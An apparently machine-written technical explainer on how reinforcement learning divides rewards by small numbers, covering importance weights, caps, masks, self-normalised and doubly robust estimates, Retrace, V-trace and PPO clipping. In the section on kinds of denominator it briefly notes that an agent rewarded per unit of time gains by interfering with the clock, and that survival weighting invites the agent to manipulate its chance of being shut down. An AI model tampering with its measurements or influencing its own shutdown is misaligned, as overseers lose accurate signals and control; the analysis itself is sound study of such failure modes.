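# What goes wrong when trained agents' rewards are divided by numbers close to zero

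## Why training methods divide rewards, and what a small denominator does

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network. For a language model, the actions are tokens, the word fragments that make up an answer. The *return* is the total reward from some point to the end of an episode, such as one game or one answer. Some methods discount later rewards so that they count for less. Training adjusts the network's parameters to increase the expected return.

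Many of these methods divide the reward, or the learning signal made from it, by some other number before the network learns from it. Most of the time this helps. When the other number comes close to zero, the quotient can become enormous, and the change to the network grows with it. The reason is visible in the basic update rule, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts in one line. With the advantage as its learning signal, the rule reads:

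$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make this action more likely. The *advantage* $A_t$ is a number that measures how much better the action turned out than a baseline, such as the average return from that situation. An answer that scores 0.7 when the average is 0.5 has an advantage of 0.2, so the update makes it more likely. If the advantage is negative, the update makes the answer less likely. Methods of this form are called *policy gradient* methods.

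A sample's contribution to the training step is proportional to its advantage, so dividing the advantage by 0.001 makes that contribution a thousand times larger. Many training programs also limit or rescale the total step, which reduces the harm, but the sample with the huge multiplier then sets the direction of the step and the rest of the batch has little effect.

### Two reasons for dividing

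One reason to divide rewards is to correct for how often something turned up in the data. Survey statisticians have long made the same kind of correction, and Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson gave the method its standard form in 1952. If a survey reaches one rural household in ten and one urban household in two, dividing by these rates makes each rural answer count ten times and each urban answer twice.

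The policy gradient already contains a division of this sort. Because $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, the update divides by the probability of the action that the agent took. Without the division, actions that the policy picks often would get more updates for that reason alone, and they could win out over better ones. A small denominator is dangerous when the numerator does not shrink along with it. This denominator rarely causes trouble because, in the usual kind of network for choosing among separate actions, the gradient of a probability is proportional to that probability, so the small number cancels.

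That happens when the data come from a different policy. The *behaviour policy* is the one that generated the data, and the *target policy* is the one that the data are meant to evaluate or train. The *importance weight* of a sample is the target policy's probability of it divided by the behaviour policy's. Multiplying each reward by its weight gives the right average for the target policy, provided that the behaviour policy gives at least some chance to everything the target policy might do. *Double Clipping* (2023) describes the dilemma that this creates for a service that learns from logs of its users' responses. Choosing at random too often spoils the service for the users. Choosing at random too seldom leaves some actions with tiny probabilities in the log, and an occasional sample then gets a huge weight. (Over a long episode the weight is a product of many such ratios, which makes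 extremes more common.)

The other reason for dividing rewards is that their scale varies between tasks. In the Atari game Pong, a point brings a reward of 1 or −1, while eating one ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can bring 1,600, so a step size that suits Pong is unlikely to suit Ms. Pac-Man. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, showed that doubling the size of the numbers a network learns to predict quadruples the updates to its lower layers. DQN, the Atari-playing system they set out to improve, clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1. A ghost then counted for no more than a point in Pong, so the agent learned to maximize how often it scored rather than its total score, and sometimes played in a visibly different way. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, losing these differences in size is acceptable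 in many Atari experiments but can hide important trade-offs in fields such as healthcare.

Van Hasselt and colleagues instead developed Pop-Art, which subtracts a running mean from the prediction targets and divides by a running standard deviation, a measure of how widely the targets scatter. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) tested it on Catch, a toy game in which a paddle has to meet a falling ball, with all rewards multiplied by 1,000. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play, the standard policy-gradient algorithm A2C scored 0.002, and A2C with Pop-Art scored 0.996. (In another of Luo's tests, plain A2C also reached 0.996 with ordinary rewards.) When Luo multiplied the rewards by 0.001, both versions stayed near zero, so in this one small game the division helped when rewards were too large but not when they were too small.

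### The simplest case

Suppose a reward of 1 turns up in the data with probability $q$, and the training program divides it by $q$ to make up for its rarity. Each sample then counts as $1/q$ with probability $q$ and as 0 otherwise, so the mean is $q \times 1/q = 1$, whatever $q$ is. The estimate therefore has no *bias*, which is how far an estimate is off on average.

*Variance* measures how much the estimate scatters from sample to sample. It is the average squared distance from the mean, which here comes to

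$$q\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^2 - 1^2 = \frac{1-q}{q}.$$

At $q = 0.5$ the variance is 1. At $q = 0.01$ it is 99, and at $q = 0.001$ it is 999.

Suppose a training program uses batches of 100 samples in that last case. About 90% of the batches contain no reward, so the estimate is 0. About 9% contain one reward, which counts as 1,000, so the estimate is 10. The rest give estimates of 20 or more. Although the method is unbiased, no batch of this size gives the right answer. To bring the typical error down to 0.1, the program would need 100 samples at $q = 0.5$ and 99,900 at $q = 0.001$.

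In a survey, the statistician can deal with this by waiting until enough answers are in. That usually isn't possible when training an agent, because the program changes the policy after every batch. Most batches teach the agent nothing about the reward, and then one produces an update ten times too large. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that neural networks are highly non-linear, so a large update can move the parameters into a region where the error is high. The damaged policy may then collect the next batch of data, so errors that would cancel in a long average need not cancel here.

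### Caps, masks and floors

The usual fix, called *capping*, clipping or truncation, is to put an upper limit on the weight after the division. If $w$ is the weight and $U$ is the limit, the program uses $\min(w, U)$ in place of $w$. *Distilling Importance Sampling for Likelihood Free Inference* (2019) credits the idea to Ionides (2008).

With a cap of 20 and $q = 0.001$, the reward counts as 20 instead of 1,000 when it appears. The variance drops from 999 to about 0.4, and the mean drops from 1 to 0.02.

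| $q$ | Weight $1/q$ | Variance | Batches of 100 with no reward | Mean with cap of 20 | Variance with cap of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | practically none | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99 | 37% | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 999 | 90% | 0.02 | 0.4 |

Whether the cap improves the estimate depends on how much data there is. The mean squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias. For $n$ samples at $q = 0.001$, this is $999/n$ without the cap and about $0.4/n + 0.96$ with it. The two are equal near $n = 1{,}040$, and with less data than that, the capped estimate has the lower error. This is a weak argument for the cap, because a program that ignored the data and always answered 0 would have an error of 1, which is hardly worse.

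The cap also biases some actions' estimates more than others. A second action that is worth only 0.1 but appears in half of the data has a weight of 2, which is below the cap, so its estimate stays at 0.1. The program now ranks it above the rare action, which is worth ten times as much but has a capped estimate of 0.02. A proposition in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) bounds the bias that the cap adds for language models. Up to constants for the size of advantages and gradients, the added bias is at most the target policy's probability of a token minus the cap times the behaviour policy's probability, wherever that difference is positive. In the example, the target policy always takes the rare action, so the difference is $1 - 20 \times 0.001 = 0.98$, which is exactly how much the cap lowered the mean.

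A program can also leave the weight out. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) argues for this when a language model learns from its own second attempts, saying that a mild bias does less harm there than the variance of the weights. The size of the bias depends on how far apart the two policies are. In the example, the mean without the weight would be 0.001.

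*Masking* discards a sample whose weight is too extreme, whereas a cap keeps the sample and sets its weight to the limit. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) lists both among the current methods for stabilising the training of language models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses masking, so a token has no effect on the update if its ratio lies below 0.5 or above 2. In the example, a mask at 20 removes the rare reward completely, so the mean and variance are both 0. The capped program undervalues the reward but still gets a small push in the right direction each time the reward appears, while the masked program gets no such push however long it trains.

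A *floor* changes the denominator before the division, so that the program divides by either $\max(q, 0.05)$ or $q + 0.05$. In this example, the first version has the same effect as a cap of 20. The second also shrinks the weights of ordinary samples, so at $q = 0.5$, where no correction was needed, the mean falls to 0.91. Many floors in real programs are far lower. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a large comparison of implementation choices, describes dividing observations and value targets by the larger of their standard deviation and $10^{-6}$. A floor that low does little more than prevent division by zero. A standard deviation of 0.00001 is still above it, so the program multiplies everything by 100,000.

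### Three kinds of denominator

The denominator in the example above is a *probability*. The weights are right on average, but a few are huge, which causes sampling noise. More data helps, as does a behaviour policy that tries rare actions more often.

When the denominator is a *spread of scores*, the main problem is that a small spread makes trivial differences look important. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a short proof for two scores. Subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives 1 and −1 (or 0.71 and −0.71, under the other common definition of the standard deviation), however wide the gap was. Scores of 0.500 and 0.501 therefore affect training as strongly as scores of 0 and 1, even if the difference of 0.001 was an accident of the scoring. The size of the result is less of a problem, because each score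 also enters the spread that divides it, so an outlier raises its own denominator. For Pop-Art, Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that if each new target moves the running statistics by one part in 10,000, the normalised target always stays between −100 and 100.

The last kind is a quantity that the agent can itself change, and it can cause problems even without sampling noise. Suppose the reward is a score $s$ divided by a running time $t$, both measured exactly. With a score of 1, a program that takes 10 seconds gets a reward of 0.1, and one that takes 0.1 seconds gets 10. Raising the score increases the reward by $1/t$ per unit, while cutting the time increases it at a rate of $s/t^2$ per second, which is 0.01 at 10 seconds and 100 at 0.1 seconds. The closer the time is to zero, the more the agent gains from reducing it further, whether by speeding up the program or by interfering with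 the clock. Larger batches would only teach the agent this more reliably. A cap limits the reward, but every cut in the measured time still increases the reward until the agent reaches the cap.

Some denominators belong to two of these kinds. For example, *survival weighting* divides by an agent's chance of not being shut down. That chance is a probability, and the agent's actions may change it, so the method is open both to sampling noise and to manipulation by the agent.

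## Learning from data that another policy produced

The clearest example of a small probability in the denominator comes from *off-policy* methods, which use episodes from one policy to evaluate or train another. For example, a hospital may want to use old records to estimate how patients would do under a new treatment policy, or a music service may want to test a recommender on its logs before releasing it. The standard tool for both is *importance sampling*, which multiplies each outcome by its importance weight.

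### The weight of a whole episode

The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's probability of each action and the environment's probability of each new situation. The environment is the same under both policies, so its factors cancel in the ratio. With $\pi$ for the target policy and $b$ for the behaviour policy, an episode $\tau$ of $T$ steps has the weight

$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

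If $G(\tau)$ is the episode's return, the average of $w(\tau)\,G(\tau)$ over the behaviour policy's episodes is

$$\sum_\tau b(\tau)\,\frac{\pi(\tau)}{b(\tau)}\,G(\tau) = \sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,G(\tau),$$

which is the target policy's expected return. The estimate is therefore unbiased, as long as $b(\tau)$ is above zero wherever $\pi(\tau)$ is. An episode that the behaviour policy never produces is missing from the sum on the left, and no weight can bring it back. For this reason Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, require a "soft" behaviour policy, one that gives every action some chance in every situation. When the condition holds, the weights average exactly 1.

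For example, in a single step with two actions, suppose the behaviour policy picks the rare action with probability 0.001 and the target policy picks it with probability 0.5. The rare action's weight is then $0.5 / 0.001 = 500$, while the common action's is about 0.5. The *second moment* of the weights, the average of $w^2$, is a useful measure of the damage. The rare action contributes $0.001 \times 500^2 = 250$ to it and the common action about 0.25. Dividing the number of samples by the second moment gives the *effective sample size*, a rough estimate of how many equally weighted samples would give the same precision. For 10,000 samples, it is about 40. Only about ten of the 10,000 contain the rare action, but they account for half of the total weight.

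Long episodes cause the same problem even when no action is rare. Suppose the behaviour policy picks each of two actions with probability 0.5 at every step, while the target policy picks the first with probability 0.9 and the second with 0.1. The ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, and the second moment for one step is $0.5 \times 1.8^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^2 = 1.64$. This is harmless in a single step, but the second moments of successive steps multiply.

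| Steps | Second moment | What 10,000 episodes are worth | Largest weight | Weight if both actions come up equally often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 141 | 71 | 357 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 19,800 | 0.5 | 127,000 | 0.00004 |
| 50 | 55 billion | practically nothing | 5.8 trillion | 0.000000000008 |

The denominator at every step in this example is 0.5, so neither a floor of 0.05 on the per-step probability nor a cap of 2 on the per-step ratio would ever take effect. The small number is the probability of the whole sequence, which is 1 in 1,024 after ten steps.

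The failure is also easy to miss. Over 50 steps, the target policy typically picks the first action 45 times, while the coin picks it at least that often in only about two episodes per billion. In most sets of 10,000 episodes generated by the coin, the weights average less than 0.01 when they should average 1. If every episode had a return of 1, the estimate would then be below 0.01, and the sample would contain no outlier that revealed the error.

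### Estimates that need smaller weights

Precup and colleagues noticed that part of the weight is unnecessary. A reward at step 3 cannot depend on the actions at steps 4 to 10, and the ratios for those steps average 1, so leaving them out does not change the mean. Their *per-decision* estimate multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that point. In the coin example, this reduces the second moment from 141 to 1.64 for the first reward and to about 12 for the fifth, but leaves it at 141 for the tenth. In a game where the only reward is for winning at the end, the per-decision estimate is no better than the plain one.

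A *self-normalised* estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes:

$$\hat{V} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

A huge weight now appears in the denominator as well, so the estimate always lies between the smallest and largest return in the data. If all returns equal 1, the estimate is exactly 1, whatever the weights are. The estimate is biased, but the bias shrinks as data accumulate. The bias is clearest with a single episode, where the weight cancels and the estimate is that episode's return, which on average is the return of the behaviour policy. Similarly, if one weight in a large dataset is far larger than the rest, the estimate depends almost entirely on that one episode.

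Precup and colleagues compared these estimates in 100 small random environments with two actions per state. The target policy took the first action 80% of the time. The behaviour policy chose evenly in one set of runs and took the first action 20% of the time in another. By the calculation above, the second moment per step is 1.36 in the even case and 3.25 in the opposed one. The plain estimate improved slowly and had high variance, and self-normalising helped a lot. The per-decision estimate was relatively efficient in the long run in the even case but slow in the opposed one. The estimate that combined self-normalising with per-decision weighting did fairly poorly in both.

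The experimenters' *tree backup* method performed best after more than a few episodes. It does not divide by the behaviour policy's probabilities, so it can be used even when they are unknown. It uses the observed outcome for the action taken and its current value estimates for the actions not taken, and weights both by the target policy's probabilities. But multiplying by these probabilities makes the influence of later rewards fade quickly, so the experimenters had to scale the factors back up at each step. The test also used small tables of values, so it is weak evidence about neural networks.

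Neither self-normalising nor dropping later ratios stops the growth with episode length, which Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, called the "curse of horizon". Their example is a ring of states. At each step the behaviour policy moves clockwise with probability $\rho$, and the target policy moves clockwise with probability $1-\rho$. Over $T$ steps the variance of the weight is exactly

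$$\left(\frac{\rho^3 + (1-\rho)^3}{\rho(1-\rho)}\right)^{T} - 1.$$

At $\rho = 0.6$ the two policies differ only slightly, but the variance reaches about 5 million after 100 steps. Liu and colleagues also proved that, in this example, the squared error of the self-normalised estimate grows exponentially with episode length.

Yet the two policies visit every state on the ring equally often. To estimate the average reward per step, it is enough to know how often the target policy is in each state and what it does there. Liu and colleagues therefore replace the product with

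$$\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_b(s)} \cdot \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{b(a \mid s)},$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ and $d_b(s)$ are the long-run shares of time that the policies spend in state $s$. On the ring the first ratio is 1, and at $\rho = 0.6$ the whole weight never exceeds 1.5, however long the episode.

The state ratio is usually unknown, so the method has to learn it from the behaviour policy's data. In a simulated taxi task with 2,000 states, the method did almost as well as averaging episodes from the target policy, and it improved with longer episodes while the standard estimates got worse. It also generally beat them on a pendulum and a traffic simulator. The taxi test was fairly easy, because the target policy and the policy mixed into the behaviour data came from the same training run, 50 iterations apart. Division by a small number is still possible, because $d_b(s)$ is close to zero if the behaviour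 policy hardly ever visits a state that the target policy visits often. Liu and colleagues cite proofs that the worst-case error of any estimator grows exponentially with the horizon, so the method depends on the problem having some helpful structure.

*Doubly robust* estimates reduce what the weight multiplies. They start from a model that predicts the reward of each action and use the data only to correct its mistakes. For one step, the estimate is the average of

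$$\hat{v}(s_i) + w_i\,\bigl(r_i - \hat{r}(s_i, a_i)\bigr),$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the model's prediction and $\hat{v}$ averages the predictions over the target policy's actions. Suppose that the rare action with weight 500 earns a reward of 1 and the model predicts 0.9. The correction is then 50, where the plain estimate would have added 500. If the reward is noisy, the weight still multiplies the noise, since no model can predict it.

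The name refers to the bias, which is zero if either the weights or the model is right. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for whole episodes, in which the error in the weights multiplies the error in the model. When probabilities are small, the weights can easily be far off. If a program estimates the rare action's probability as 0.002 when it is really 0.001, the weight is 250 instead of 500, and the data correct only half of the model's mistake. Over many steps, the corrections still contain products of ratios, so the curse of horizon applies to whatever the model fails to predict.

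### Recommenders that learn from logs

Commercial recommender systems use these methods. A log records what the system showed, to whom, and whether the person clicked, watched or listened, but not how the person would have reacted to other items. The denominator is the chance that the old system showed the item, and with millions of items, most of these chances are tiny.

The obvious fix is to cap the importance weights, and Ionides (2008), in *Truncated Importance Sampling*, worked out how high to set the cap. The bias vanishes as the cap rises, and the variance is at most proportional to the cap divided by the number of samples $n$. Both therefore go to zero if the cap grows with $n$ but more slowly than $n$. Ionides recommends a rate of $\sqrt{n}$ as a good general choice, and in a toy problem with 1,000 samples, this came close to the best possible cap.

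The rule sets how fast the cap grows with the sample size, and the cap can still increase the error at a particular sample size. For 10,000 of the ten-step episodes above, the cap would be 100. It affects only the episodes in which the first action comes up ten times in a row, and lowers their weight from 357 to 100. The second moment of the weights drops from 141 to 26, but their average is now 0.75 instead of 1. If every return were 1, the typical error would rise from 0.12 to 0.26. Ionides also gives a way to choose the cap from the data, by minimising an estimate of the squared error.

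Training adds a problem that evaluation does not have, because the program searches for the policy with the best estimate and will find one whose estimate is wrong. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, called this *propensity overfitting*. A propensity is the behaviour policy's probability of the logged action. In their example, restated with rewards instead of losses, there are $k$ questions with $k$ possible answers each, and the right answer earns 2 while every wrong answer earns 1. The old system answered at random, so each logged answer had probability $1/k$. Suppose a new policy repeats the logged answer to each question. If no question appears twice in the log, every weight is $k$, and the estimated reward is at least $k$. With 1,000 questions, a policy whose true value is about 1 appears to earn at least 1,000, although no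 policy can earn more than 2.

Subtracting 2 from every reward does not solve the problem. Right answers now earn 0 and wrong ones −1. A policy that avoids every logged answer has weights of zero, so its estimate is 0, the same as a perfect policy's. With either set of rewards, the program can raise its estimate by changing the sum of the weights, without learning which answers are good.

The average weight should be close to 1, so it can serve as an alarm. Swaminathan and Joachims went further and trained on the self-normalised estimate. A policy that copies the log then scores the log's own average reward, and adding a constant to all rewards just adds it to the estimate. They tested this on four datasets in which each item has several labels. A policy trained on 5% of the data chose labels, and the learning programs saw only how many of them were wrong. Both programs capped the weights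 and penalised variance, so they differed mainly in the estimate. These are the results on a dataset with 22 labels:

| Estimate used in training | Rewards shifted to be | Average weight | Wrong labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | negative | 0.000 | 17.3 |
| Plain | positive | 2.80 | 2.15 |
| Self-normalised | negative | 0.94 | 2.08 |
| Self-normalised | positive | 0.94 | 2.07 |

With negative rewards, the plain estimate trained a policy to avoid the logged actions so thoroughly that it did worse than random guessing, which would get 11 labels wrong. The policy that produced the log got 3.4 wrong. Self-normalising alone was not enough, since the error rose from 2.07 to 3.61 without the variance penalty. Self-normalising also divides by the sum of the weights, which can itself be close to zero. If a policy avoids every logged action, the sum is zero and the estimate is undefined.

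The best-known test on real users is from YouTube. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) trained one of the programs that nominate videos for the homepage and side panel. REINFORCE is the basic policy gradient method. The reward combined user activity over the next 4 to 10 hours, and the training logs came from a mixture of older recommenders.

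A simulation with ten items showed the need for a correction. Item $i$ earned a reward of $i$, and the old policy favoured the worst items. Training without importance weights produced a policy that spread its choices around the middle items and picked the best one less than 5% of the time. With the weights, the policy settled on the best item.

For the real system, the full weight would have been a product of ratios over all later recommendations. Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio for the current recommendation, which added some bias but greatly reduced variance. They could not look up the ratio's denominator because they did not control all the older recommenders, and some of those always made the same choice in a given situation. They therefore used a second output of the network to estimate how likely the mixture of older recommenders was to show each video. They also capped the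 weight at $e^3$, about 20.

To test the cap, they compared this production model with one whose cap was $e^5$, or about 148. With the higher cap, users' viewing time fell by a statistically significant 0.52%. Their explanation is that the policy could overfit to a few logged videos that happened to get high rewards. This is good evidence that large weights do harm in a deployed system, but the test compared only two caps in one system, and a cap of 5 or 10 might have done better still. Self-normalising the weights brought no further improvement in this system.

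Their other experiments measured the effect of the correction itself. Adding the weights nearly tripled the share of nominations that went to videos outside the top ranks. Users watched 0.53% more videos, but watch time did not change significantly. A further change accounted for YouTube showing many videos at once. It multiplies the update by up to 16 for videos that the policy rarely picks and by nearly zero once a video is likely to appear, which leaves room for others. This raised watch time by 0.85%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these gains cannot be added together, because each improved system became the baseline for the next test.

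### Work since 2025

Newer recommenders have put back some of the ratios that YouTube left out. Matveev and colleagues trained a music recommender on Yambda-5B, a large public dataset, and kept up to a fixed number of ratios from the current and later steps. This gave a higher expected reward than a single ratio. They started the new policy as a copy of the estimated behaviour policy, so every ratio was 1 at first and moved away from 1 only during training. They evaluated the policy using a doubly robust estimate with a trained model of how listeners respond. They did not self-normalise, because sessions differ in length and their steps would have been weighted unevenly. The gains are off-policy estimates, so unlike the results of YouTube's live tests, they depend on the estimated denominators and the listener model.

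Self-normalising has also lost some of its standing as the default. London, Buchholz and colleagues, in *Self-Normalized Off-Policy Estimators for Ranking*, had recommended it for ranked lists on the strength of tests with synthetic data. Jeunen (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, proved that subtracting a well-chosen constant $\beta$ is at least as good once there are enough data. The estimate is

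$$\beta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\,(r_i - \beta).$$

With large samples, self-normalising is equivalent to setting $\beta$ to the target policy's true value, which is usually not the best choice. Suppose the rare action with weight 500 earns 1 and the common action earns 0, so the target policy's value is 0.5. The variance per sample is about 250 for the plain estimate and 63 for the self-normalised one. Setting $\beta$ to its best value, about 1.001, reduces the variance to zero, because the weight of 500 then multiplies a difference between reward and $\beta$ of only about −0.001, and every sample gives exactly 0.5.

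Real rewards are noisy, so the gain would be smaller. The program also has to estimate the constant from the same data, which it could not do in this example until the rare action had appeared. Jeunen still considers self-normalising a convenient default for very small samples, but writes that general reliance on it "may be misplaced". In simulated recommendation tests in the thesis *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025), the best constant also gave lower errors than both self-normalised and doubly robust estimates.

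Other methods change the weights. *From Weighting to Modeling* (2026) fits a smooth curve that relates the weighted rewards to the behaviour policy's probabilities, so a single sample with a tiny probability has less influence. In its tests, this lowered the variance while keeping the bias low. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (Spear, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) combines the bounded results of self-normalised estimates with the linear form of plain ones. Its method outperformed strong baselines, particularly when the assumed behaviour policy was wrong. Both papers address one-step problems, where ratios are not multiplied together across steps.

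If several older policies contributed to a log, one may have often shown an item that another almost never showed. *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) derives the weights that minimise variance for such a log while keeping the estimate unbiased.

Avoiding small denominators when collecting the data is better still. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies how to choose the old system's probabilities so that later estimates have low bias and variance. Experiments that adapt as they go tend to produce small denominators, because they try an apparently bad option less and less often. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) counters the resulting growth in variance by giving each new observation less weight the higher its predicted standard deviation. This keeps late observations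 with tiny probabilities from dominating the average.

None of these methods can supply the missing data for an action that the old system never took. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) lists new actions and deterministic logging among the field's unsolved problems, and tries to address them with logs from other domains. Those logs help only to the extent that people in the other domains respond similarly, and the original log cannot be used to check this for an action it does not contain.

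## Capping the ratio in game-playing agents

Deep reinforcement learning relies heavily on off-policy data even for video games, because playing new games takes computing time, although a program, unlike a hospital, can always generate new data. Some agents store past play in a *replay memory* and learn from it repeatedly. Others spread the playing over hundreds of processors, whose copies of the policy lag a few updates behind the one in training. In both cases, the current policy's probability of an action, divided by the older policy's, can become very large. Researchers have mostly dealt with this by capping the ratio at each step.

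### Retrace and V-trace

Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016), in *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning*, found a way to cap the ratio without biasing the final result. Their method, Retrace, learns *action values*. $Q(s,a)$ is the predicted return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following the target policy afterwards. At each step, the program compares this prediction with the reward it received plus the predicted value of the next situation, averaged over the target policy's actions. The difference is the prediction error. Retrace corrects the value of an early action with the errors from later steps, and multiplies each error by one factor for every action since then:

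$$c_t = \min\left(1, \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}\right)$$

The cap causes no lasting bias because the capped ratio multiplies the prediction errors, which average zero once the predictions are right for the target policy and still average zero after the program shrinks them. Munos and colleagues proved that the expected updates converge to the target policy's true values for any factors between zero and the full ratio.

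Capping the ratios slows learning. In the earlier coin example, the ratios were 1.8 and 0.2, so the capped factors are 1 and 0.2, which average 0.6. Over ten steps, the product of the capped factors never exceeds 1, whereas the product of the full ratios could reach 357. But the capped product averages only 0.006, so an event ten steps later has hardly any direct influence on the first action's value, and the program needs many updates to pass the information back.

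Tree backup, an older method that avoids the division, has this problem even when the two policies are identical. With two equally likely actions, the product of its factors shrinks to about 0.001 after ten steps, while Retrace's stays at 1. When Munos and colleagues compared the methods on 60 Atari games using a replay memory, Retrace scored best on 30 and tree backup on 15. *Agent57* (2020), a later Atari agent, used Retrace with the same cap of 1.

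Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, adapted the idea to a system that learned from up to 250,000 frames of play per second. Its network predicts only $V(s)$, the value of a situation, and not the value of each action. The prediction error then depends on which action the behaviour policy happened to take, so the error needs a ratio of its own. Their method, V-trace, therefore uses two capped ratios. The corrected value of a situation $s_0$, from $n$ steps of play, is

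$$v(s_0) = V(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} c_i\right) \rho_t \,\bigl(r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\bigr),$$

$$\rho_t = \min\left(\bar\rho, \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}\right), \qquad c_i = \min\left(\bar c, \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{b(a_i \mid s_i)}\right).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the last bracket is the prediction error. The cap $\bar c$ works as in Retrace. It limits a product of many ratios, and it affects how fast the method learns but not what it converges to. The cap $\bar\rho$ applies to only one ratio at a time, so the variance from this ratio does not multiply over long episodes, but it does change the final result. Espeholt and colleagues proved that, with a table of values, V-trace converges to the values of the policy

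$$\pi_{\bar\rho}(a \mid s) = \frac{\min\bigl(\bar\rho\, b(a \mid s),\, \pi(a \mid s)\bigr)}{\sum_{a'} \min\bigl(\bar\rho\, b(a' \mid s),\, \pi(a' \mid s)\bigr)}.$$

This policy lies between the behaviour policy and the target policy, and the formula makes the bias exact. Take again the rare action that the behaviour policy picks with probability 0.001 and the target policy with probability 0.5, and suppose that it earns 1 while the common action earns 0:

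| Cap $\bar\rho$ | Chance of the rare action under $\pi_{\bar\rho}$ | Value that V-trace learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| 10 | 2% | 0.02 |
| 100 | 17% | 0.17 |
| 500 or more | 50% | 0.5 (correct) |

With a cap of 1, V-trace practically ignores the target policy's preference for the rare action. The bias is much smaller when the policies are closer. In the coin example, where the target policy picks the first action 90% of the time, the same cap lowers this to 83%. V-trace always learns the value of some actual policy, whereas the plain capped estimate may not. If both actions in the rare-action example earned 1, V-trace would correctly learn 1, while the plain estimate with a cap of 1 would be about 0.5.

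To test the correction, Espeholt and colleagues trained agents on five tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments. They compared V-trace with three alternatives. One used no correction. Another added a floor of $10^{-6}$ in the gradient calculation, to stop the logarithm of a tiny probability from causing numerical trouble. The last applied a single capped ratio to the policy update and left the value predictions uncorrected. These are the average final returns when half of each batch came from a replay memory, which makes the data more off-policy:

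| Task | V-trace | Single ratio | Floor | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water maze | 47.1 | 54.7 | 30.4 | 35.0 |
| Keys and doors | 35.8 | 34.4 | 30.2 | 21.1 |
| Laser tag | 34.5 | 26.4 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Finding goals | 250.8 | 204.8 | 101.5 | 85.0 |
| Collecting fruit | 46.9 | 41.6 | 37.6 | 11.2 |

The floor prevented some numerical failures but did not correct the mismatch between the policies, and on laser tag it performed almost as badly as no correction. Without the replay memory, V-trace was best on three tasks and the single ratio on two. These figures average the best three of 24 hyperparameter settings, so they measure each method's performance after tuning.

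Espeholt and colleagues tried values of 1, 10 and 100 for $\bar\rho$, and 1 worked best. At that setting the ratio can only reduce a sample's influence, so the agent no longer corrects for rare actions. This matters little if the behaviour policy is only a few updates old.

### PPO's clipped objective

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, deals with a ratio that starts at 1 and drifts. The program collects a batch of data with the current policy and then makes several updates from it, so after the first update the data are already slightly off-policy. With $r$ for the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed that training should maximize the average of

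$$\min\bigl(r A,\; \text{clip}(r,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\bigr),$$

where $A$ is the advantage and the clip function moves any ratio outside the limits to the nearer limit. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. Between them the clip does nothing. Outside them, the result depends on the sign of the advantage:

| Advantage | Ratio | Term | Effect on the action's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
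| Positive | Above 1.2 | $1.2A$ | None |
| Positive | Below 0.8 | $rA$ | Raises it |
| Negative | Below 0.8 | $0.8A$ | None |
| Negative | Above 1.2 | $rA$ | Lowers it, more strongly the larger the ratio |

Where the term is constant, its gradient is zero, so this batch stops raising the probability of a good action once it has become 20% more likely, and stops lowering the probability of a bad action once it has become 20% less likely. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the full term still applies and the update moves it back.

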